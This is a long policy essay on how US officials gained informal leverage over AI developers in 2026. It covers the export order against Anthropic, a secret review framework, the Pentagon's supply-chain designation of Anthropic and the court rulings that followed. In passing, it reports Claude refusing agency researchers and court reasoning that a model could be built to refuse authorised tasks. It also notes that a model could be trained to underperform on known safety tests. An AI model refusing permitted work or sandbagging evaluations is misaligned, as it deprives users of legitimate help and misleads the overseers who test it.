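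The formula also assumes that conceding removes the danger. Strictly, *q* is the difference between the chance of an order if the company refuses and the chance if it concedes. If officials had to follow a published standard based only on the model, the company's behaviour in other matters would make no difference. Both *q* and the leverage would be zero, however slow the courts were. But if officials can make another demand next month, conceding reduces the danger very little, and a company that expects this has a reason to refuse the first demand.

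Whether a company gives in to a shutdown threat depends on more than the sales it would lose. A start-up with one product and three months' cash might not survive 18 days offline, so it could give in even if the dollar loss would be small. A large company has to consider whether its staff would resign if they learned what it had agreed to.

A more serious problem is that the concessions the public should worry about most may cost the company little. Changing a chatbot's answers about trade policy costs almost no revenue, so a threat worth $29 million is still more than enough to secure the change. Fast review protects a company against expensive demands, but it does much less for users, who are harmed when the company gives in to demands like this one.

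### Why the threat leaves no record

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the executive can remove a model from the market without meeting a set threshold, applying known criteria or publishing its reasons, and that the company can neither appeal the decision nor have a court review it. It warns that a president could use this power against a company whose model he considers "too woke", or whose answers he calls misinformation.

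The June order came in a private letter from Lutnick. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode ever appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. But a judge can still read the letter, which cited two legal provisions, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over it.

Cato's complaint applies much better to a threat. A threat may come with no letter, date or legal ground, and the official can honestly say that she called about safety. The company that conceded has no loss to sue over and still depends on her goodwill, so it has strong reason to keep quiet. Users see only that the product has changed. Courts can act against officials who coerce companies over speech, but only if someone brings evidence of the coercion.

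This makes the charge hard to test. No public evidence shows that an AI company has given up something unrelated to safety in order to avoid a shutdown. Secret bargains would leave little evidence, so its absence is only mildly reassuring, but it is not a sign of guilt either. The events of 2026 can still show whether the conditions for such bargains exist.

### The voluntary review of June 2

Under the voluntary review in the June 2 executive order, officials get up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before other trusted partners, and they may help the developer choose those partners. Just Security notes that the order doesn't state what the 30 days are for, though press coverage suggests that officials would use them to find and address vulnerabilities.

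Some readers thought the order too weak to worry about. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treated it as a minimal step by an administration that felt it had to do something. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed its rejection of mandatory licensing, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review could still become gatekeeping that favours established companies, or give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

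In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger thezvi predicted that no frontier developer would dare to stay out. He also quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who found that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for giving their views on who may receive it after the 30 days. Chilson thought officials could use these gaps to "pick winners and losers". Like a slow court, a missing deadline leaves *d* in the formula above without a limit.

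The order's clause against licensing also protects companies less than it appears to. It applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves any authority agencies already have by law. Another clause bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government, so a company that thinks the review has become compulsory can't sue on the basis of the clause against licensing.

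The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models ten days after the signing. *License To Model*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, describes the result as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The department later lifted the controls only for those two models, so the threat to future models from any developer remains, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

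*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior administration official attributed the June order to the way Anthropic reacted to concerns about Fable 5, and said the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust. Regulators everywhere are tougher on companies that dismiss their concerns, and there is nothing sinister in that. But if a company's attitude helps decide whether it gets an order, *q* depends on how the company behaves towards officials, which is the condition for leverage.

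### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. The company said it had previewed the model to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI presented the limited release as a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

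An informal request kept a finished product off the general market for about 12 days. Judging by Altman's words, OpenAI would almost certainly have acted differently if the government had not asked, but those words don't show why it agreed. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and he is very likely right.

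There is some evidence for a milder explanation, however, which is that OpenAI was already inclined to cooperate. Within days of the June 2 signing, and so probably before the order to Anthropic, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Altman posted that the executive order "gets the balance right", as Lawfare reports. But offering to show models to officials is a smaller step than holding back a launch.

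Officials were worried about cyberattacks, and their request also addressed that danger by asking OpenAI to release a model with strong cyber abilities in stages. Even if OpenAI agreed because it feared an order, it gave up nothing unrelated to safety, as far as outsiders know. The episode is good evidence that a request can now have the same effect as an order, but it does little to show that officials have abused this.

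The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the launch, argued that the two cases together confirmed that the executive order had set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Two cases in one month were limited evidence for that conclusion, but the secrecy of the framework that followed made it harder to dismiss.

### The unpublished framework

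The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished by the start of August, and White House staff went through it with companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that this was "baffling" and objected to regulating through rules that were both secret and voluntary.

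On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on, and then sued. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would be valuable for only weeks, because new models were already passing through the review.

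The first release, in September, ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government had blacked out almost everything of substance. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any part of 30 more records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of those records, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government invoked exemptions for classified information, information protected by other statutes and privileged internal documents. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, based on a copy of the letter. By early December the White House had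 apparently still not published the framework.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. A developer that knew the exact cyber tests could train a model to do badly on them, and companies have trade secrets to protect. These reasons apply less well to the basic terms, such as how long officials may take and what happens if they object. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other things the public doesn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

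Outsiders can't easily learn about the reviews from the companies either. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive, but a company with a worse experience could have kept it to itself.

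In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner makes the fullest case that the administration's steps have together created a licensing system, though no single step did. He argues that the president now in effect decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public, all without a statute.

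The word "licensing" partly fits the framework. A developer submits its model, officials examine it, and a launch may have to wait for their approval. But a company can still legally refuse and release its model, which a true licensing law would forbid. The government might do nothing in response, but until a company tries, nobody can say how voluntary the framework is. The framework is also worse for companies than a licensing law in one respect, because such a law would normally give them published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal.

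Conner's think tank regularly opposes the administration, but Cato, Chilson and the Foundation for American Innovation, which come from the free-market side, share much of his worry. Conner also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, which makes his conclusion harder to dismiss as partisan. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

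### Michael's remark about export controls

In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, openly described export controls as a way to manage AI companies. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, where he handles relations with the developers. Cato wrote that Michael had said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

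The original is The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, which reports a video interview. The word "cooperate", which Cato puts in quotation marks, comes from the reporters' headline and summary and may not be Michael's. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official had already named export controls as one possible means of pressure. The interviewers asked Michael whether such controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were. He compared them with past limits on exporting encryption, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

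Michael also cited Anthropic as an example. He said the company refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic disputes that it refused. Michael then said people could count on the president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

In that last sentence, Michael may only have been promising quick action against a dangerous model. But nobody has defined a "real issue", and he had just accepted the idea of keeping companies in line. In the same interview he ruled out discussing Anthropic's return to the Pentagon; the two have been in a legal fight since the spring. A company listening to this would have trouble telling whether he was speaking as the official who handles safety incidents or as the official whose department is in dispute with one of the developers.

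The remark is best read as evidence of a threat, but it is weak evidence of an improper purpose. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export control, had said something similar to Congress in July. Two officials from different departments have now publicly told companies that they may face export controls over a process that is supposed to be voluntary.

Other officials with power over the developers sit on the same task force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Cato says the FTC intends to act against AI companies whose ideological bias it considers deceptive. Having several tools gives officials more leverage, because a company that feels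 safe from export controls may still fear an investigation, and officials can choose the tool a court is least likely to examine.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, shows how softer pressure can work. Signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism. In early December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have its board committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is much less worrying than the secret framework because its promises concern safety and outsiders can check at least some of them. But nobody has announced what will happen to a company that misses a date, and any punishment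 would have to come from the same discretionary tools.

### Leniency for favoured companies

Officials can also misuse a shutdown power by leaving a friendly company alone, which adds to the pressure on its competitors. A company can expect to lose more customers each day if its model is switched off while its rivals stay online, so *L* rises and the threat gives officials more leverage.

Conner gives two hypothetical examples. The government could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, with early access to a powerful model before an election, and reject the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor his family had invested in. Neither is known to have happened. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* alleges that the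 administration has a record of using regulation to pit companies against each other for favourable treatment, though Protect Democracy is a plaintiff and is arguing its own side.

The closest precedent is TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before it took effect. On January 20 President Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days if the president certified progress towards a sale, but Trump did not use that procedure. The pause lasted until January 2026, when ByteDance completed a deal moving TikTok's US business into a new joint venture.

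Declining to enforce the law also gave the president leverage. The law set penalties for app stores of up to $5,000 per user, and TikTok claimed about 170 million American users, so Apple and Google each faced a theoretical liability of roughly $850 billion. They restored the app after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in letters that they would face no penalty. The letters became public only months later, through a Freedom of Information Act request. Those assurances probably would not bind a later administration, and both companies were relying on the president's continued goodwill for protection from a law that the Supreme Court had upheld.

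Trump set aside a clear statutory deadline on TikTok for a year, and nobody stopped him. That precedent is troubling, even though his defenders can reasonably reply that he was buying time for a sale that eventually happened and that tens of millions of people wanted to keep the app.

It would be even easier to favour an AI company. Everyone could see that TikTok was still online after the deadline, but no statute says which AI models officials must restrict, so if they spared a favoured company, outsiders would see only a normal launch. McGuire noted on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration had left the Biden-era controls on AI models unenforced, yet had imposed new ones on Anthropic. Officials who can ignore a general rule and send private letters when they choose have about as much room for favouritism as export law can give them.

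### Whether this is ordinary regulation

Defenders of the government can answer that leverage alone is not abuse, because every regulator has it. A drug company wants to stay on good terms with the Food and Drug Administration, and a bank with its examiners. Regulators usually begin with a request and keep a severe penalty in reserve, and many companies would ignore them without it. Even CEPA, whose essay condemns the June order, accepts that voluntary frameworks may need tools with "real coercive weight" behind them.

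Drug regulation makes it harder for officials to slip an unrelated demand into a safety decision, because they have to explain the decision in terms of safety to somebody outside the agency. A drug company that fails to win approval gets a letter setting out what was wrong with its application. The US Health Secretary can suspend an approved drug immediately as an imminent hazard, but must then offer the maker an expedited hearing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested an FDA-style system for AI, according to CSIS. Companies resisted it as too burdensome, though it might have left them less exposed to informal pressure than the arrangement they got.

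CEPA also sees a pattern of the administration increasing pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. It bases this on two episodes, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk and the June order. In the second, officials had at least a plausible safety concern. The pattern is suggestive, but the episodes could equally be repeated clashes between a company and a government over serious matters.

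Large AI companies have leverage of their own. Trump called off the first signing of the June executive order because he thought it would slow innovation, and the version he later signed cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Officials had considered barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, but Homeland Security News Wire reports that industry resistance kept the ban out of the order. Agencies and allied governments also use the companies' models to defend their networks, which gives officials a reason to keep the models running. Michael suspects that some companies ask for regulation to stop their rivals from getting ahead, and Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety fears to build a "moat" against competition.

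A company has leverage of its own when government agencies depend on its model, which probably makes officials more cautious about shutting that model down. This leverage is also a reason to give elected governments some hold over AI companies, which would otherwise have the stronger position in some disputes. But it mainly protects the largest developers, because a smaller company whose model no agency depends on has little to bargain with.

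A balance of power between officials and companies also does not protect anyone else. If each side needs something from the other, they may make a deal in which the company gets its launch date and the official gets a chatbot that says less about politically sensitive topics. The users harmed by the deal would have no say in it, and under a secret framework they would have no way of learning about it.

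## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the charge of retaliation

At least one official threat to an AI company has become public. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with severe penalties unless it changed its contract terms by a set time. Anthropic publicly refused, and the government carried out one of the threats. Anthropic then sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

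The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin decided the case without a trial, mostly on undisputed facts. Some of those facts come from Anthropic's witnesses, but the government had a chance to contradict them and did not.

### The contract terms

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting an AI system kill without a human decision.

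These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits. For a long time they did not seem to worry the government. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department insisted on a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake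 could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The department's argument

Hegseth held that the military decides how to use its tools, within the law. On January 9 he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, so at least formally the demand was not aimed only at Anthropic. He told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

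Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, made a more concrete complaint to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is probably the department's best argument, because even though Anthropic had offered the call as a way to relax a ban, a commander would still have to wait for a supplier's answer in the middle of an operation.

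Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. He also argues on democratic grounds that voters can remove the people who direct the military but can't remove Anthropic's executives.

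These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but much weaker reasons to punish Anthropic for refusing. A usage limit on Claude does not stop the department from using a competitor's product for the same purpose, so the limit amounts to a veto only if Claude is hard to replace.

### The threats and the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her description of the meeting. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make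 it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Lin considered these threats inconsistent, because using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. They may be less inconsistent than she suggests, because a customer is most vulnerable to a supplier it cannot do without. An official worried about that dependence might try either to control the supplier or to get rid of it. But this worry does not explain how far the government went next.

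On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. The next afternoon President Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

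Agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on a platform it runs for other agencies, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Offices in the Commerce Department removed the company's products in early March.

After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designations on March 3. Anthropic received the notices on the morning of March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the determination behind one of the designations until March 19, ten days after it sued.

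### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The California case concerns 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The Washington case concerns 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which refers to "any person", according to *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a law firm's article on Mondaq.

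| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Main legal ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic | The government's actions were probably retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids | Blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the § 4713 designation | Reluctance to override the Pentagon during an active military conflict | The designation stayed in force |
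| August 27 | Northern District of California | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Retaliation, denial of due process and violation of § 3252 | Permanent injunction against the § 3252 designation and related agency actions |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Judgment for the Pentagon, 2–1 | § 4713 requires no hostile intent, and the Pentagon's fear was reasonable | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

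In April the Washington judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

### The finding of retaliation

Lin's March ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*) was provisional. She wrote that the record "strongly suggests" that the government's stated reasons were "pretextual" and that its real motive was unlawful retaliation (Breaking Defense, 2026). In August, when she had the government's full record, she found that the government had retaliated.

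Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' own writing. Besides the two posts, she cited a memorandum in which Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and gave this as a reason the risk had grown. The timing also suggested retaliation. The usage limits had existed for two years, but Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government then announced its penalties the day after Amodei's statement.

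Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the lawyers also said the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If so, she reasoned, accepting the term would not have saved Anthropic. The officials' own words are stronger evidence of retaliation than this reasoning, which is not entirely convincing because the Pentagon could sensibly trust a supplier that had agreed to its terms more than one that had refused.

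The Pentagon's security argument also weakened in court. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

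The Pentagon also admitted procedural errors. Section 3252 allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives officials had considered. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's directive violated the separation of powers, and its claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

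### The appeals court's answer

A month later Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk to national security, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Katsas started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he concluded the department could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. This danger differs from the remote off switch in Michael's memorandum. Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, but it decides before delivery how the model will behave. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a crude restriction, but perhaps not a refusal that occurs only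 in unusual circumstances.

The evidence that this had happened was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and a statement by Anthropic that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin writes that the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Lin also describes what may be the other episode, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a contractor, questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

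According to Steptoe, the appeals court majority required only that the Pentagon's decision be reasonable, not that it be right, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but thought its motives did not matter under § 4713. They also excused the Pentagon for skipping the procedures the law requires before a designation, because they thought the outcome would have been the same.

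Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported. She wrote in her dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection is strong because many software products have built-in limits, and if the supplier's motive is irrelevant, officials could call almost any of those limits a security risk. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreigners to "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

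The different wording of the two statutes explains why one designation could be lawful and the other unlawful, but not why the judges disagreed about retaliation. The Washington majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation and that its public advocacy had nothing to do with it. Lin found that its public advocacy was a substantial motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, so it is hard to see how he could have been retaliating in only one. Lin also had to judge the president's post and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, where the hostility is most obvious.

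On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided on the request by early December. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

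For now, both judgments apply. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and tell contractors not to use it in their work for the department, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban.

### Losing one customer and losing all of them

The Pentagon may stop buying Claude, as any dissatisfied customer may. Lin accepted this, and neither of her rulings required the department to use Anthropic's products. Anthropic loses the contract, but its other customers in the United States and abroad can still use Claude, and the company can look for new ones. A shutdown order cuts off those other customers too, although they had no part in the dispute.

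Hegseth's post blurred this distinction. A manufacturer might sell tyres to the army and to ordinary motorists, and use Claude to answer the motorists' emails. The Pentagon might have good reasons to keep Claude out of the work it pays for, but under Hegseth's post the manufacturer would also have had to stop using Claude for the emails or give up its army contract. Lin called this a "secondary boycott" and found that the law gave Hegseth no power to impose it. Applied across the Pentagon's many suppliers, the boycott would have worked like a partial shutdown order that Anthropic's customers carried out under threat of losing military business.

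The § 3252 designation that followed was narrower, legally excluding Anthropic only from contracts involving national-security systems. But the post had already alarmed customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. It made this estimate as a party to the lawsuit, and the March injunction came before anyone could test it.

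Courts give the government some extra latitude over speech when it is managing its own contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied it that latitude because its actions against Anthropic were "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power". Judge Lin added that the government would have lost even with the extra latitude.

The restriction that the D.C. Circuit upheld falls somewhere in between. The Pentagon may limit which tools other companies use, but only in their work for the Pentagon, so this is still recognisably a customer's decision about what it is buying. The president's instruction to every agency is harder to classify. A government can choose its suppliers, but agencies with different needs all dropped Claude within days because of one post, and none had to decide for itself that the product was unsuitable.

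### NSPM-11 and the government's own fear of a switch

On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It directs agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means", as quoted by Just Security, to prevent suppliers from being able to disable or degrade an AI system that national-security staff depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

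The provision is a better way to address the fear behind the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. It applies to every supplier, does not require officials to decide whether a company is hostile, and lets a company find out what it must do before it signs. The clause on material changes would also cover much of what worried Katsas. The administration's choice to write a general rule is some evidence that its concern is sincere, although it wrote the rule three months after the designation, when it needed to defend that decision in court.

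Less reassuringly, the memorandum also directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A company would find it much harder to predict which conduct officials will later consider inconsistent with their policy than to check whether it has the technical means to disable a system. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Just Security that the memorandum was "a study in conflicting impulses", because the government wants as much commercial AI as it can get but fears the choices that suppliers build into it.

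The government is right to fear depending on a system that someone else can turn off. A hospital or an allied ministry that relies on Claude has the same reason to fear a shutdown order, but is less able to protect itself. The Pentagon can write protection into its contracts or run the model on systems that Anthropic cannot reach. Other customers can demand a promise of uninterrupted service, but Anthropic could not keep it if the government ordered the model offline.

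### What the dispute proves about the June 12 order

Lin's findings concern decisions made in February and March. Neither she nor the D.C. Circuit ruled on why the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to cut off foreign users. The Pentagon dispute can still be evidence of motive, because some of the same people were involved in both.

The president is the most important official involved in both the February dispute and the June export order. He publicly threatened Anthropic in February and, according to the Wall Street Journal, approved the June decision. Bessent carried out the February directive at the Treasury and was on the June calls with Amodei. So even if Hegseth had no part in the export order, that would not be enough to rule out retaliation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had also not ended by June. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply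 chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in the week before the order.

In court, officials defended the designation by saying they could not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this distrust was mainly about the company's public criticism. After the June order, administration sources again complained of lost trust and of the company's attitude. The similarity may point to retaliation, but Anthropic's additions to the list of organisations with access to Mythos were a much better reason for distrust than an interview with the New York Times.

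Some of the evidence weighs against the charge of retaliation. Parts of the government were willing to work with Anthropic while the Pentagon was defending the designation. In April, Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The June order also followed a specific technical report and lasted only 18 days, whereas the Pentagon was still defending its designation more than eight months after making it.

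An official's hostility toward a company is a reason to check a decision against it carefully, but the decision may still be justified. To find out whether hostility affected the decision, one would ask whether the government also restricts other companies that pose the same risk. By that test, the Commerce Department's decision to restrict only Anthropic's models is better evidence of unequal treatment than anything Hegseth wrote, though it is not conclusive if Mythos had abilities that its rivals lacked.

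In the Pentagon case, Lin could compare the government's public claims with its internal memorandum, the dates on its paperwork and its negotiator's emails from the time. Nobody outside the government has been able to do this for the June order. The charge of retaliation would be much weaker if a technical assessment written before 5:21 p.m. on June 12 concluded that Fable 5 was dangerous in a way its competitors were not, however much officials disliked the company. If officials wrote their only assessment afterwards, as Michael wrote his memorandum after the president's post, the charge would be much stronger.

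## What courts can review, and how fast

A lawsuit is the usual way to find out when officials wrote an assessment and what it concluded. A company that receives a secret letter can show it to a judge, under seal if necessary. The Cato Institute argues that because the executive doesn't have to publish its reasons, a company "has no way to turn to the courts", but that is wrong as a statement of law. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order within 11 days. Anthropic itself had sued the Pentagon in March and won an injunction in 17 days.

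The export regulations seem to allow a company to appeal to the Commerce Department's under secretary, who runs the bureau that issues the orders. Cato also says there is no appeal, which seems wrong as worded, but it has a point because Congress has removed the kind of court review that would help a company most.

### What the export statute rules out

Most challenges to a federal agency use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets a judge demand the agency's records, check its reasons against its evidence, and cancel a decision that is arbitrary or based on a misreading of the law. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's work under the Export Control Reform Act from this review and from the duty to consult the public before making a rule. The two exceptions concern hearings on civil penalties. A company could in theory ignore an order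 and defend itself at such a hearing, but it would risk criminal charges.

Courts can still review some claims despite the exemption. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), both sides accepted that the export statute does not expressly bar all judicial review. The trial judge had considered and rejected a constitutional claim by FedEx, and the appeals judges considered and rejected its claim that the department had exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, that judges should hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly forbidden it.

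So a company can argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but not merely that officials weighed the evidence badly, which was the main issue in June. If Amazon's findings were as minor as Anthropic says, a judge applying the APA might have cancelled the order for that reason alone. Under § 4821, a judge could agree with Anthropic about the jailbreak and still leave the order in place.

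### Action beyond statutory authority

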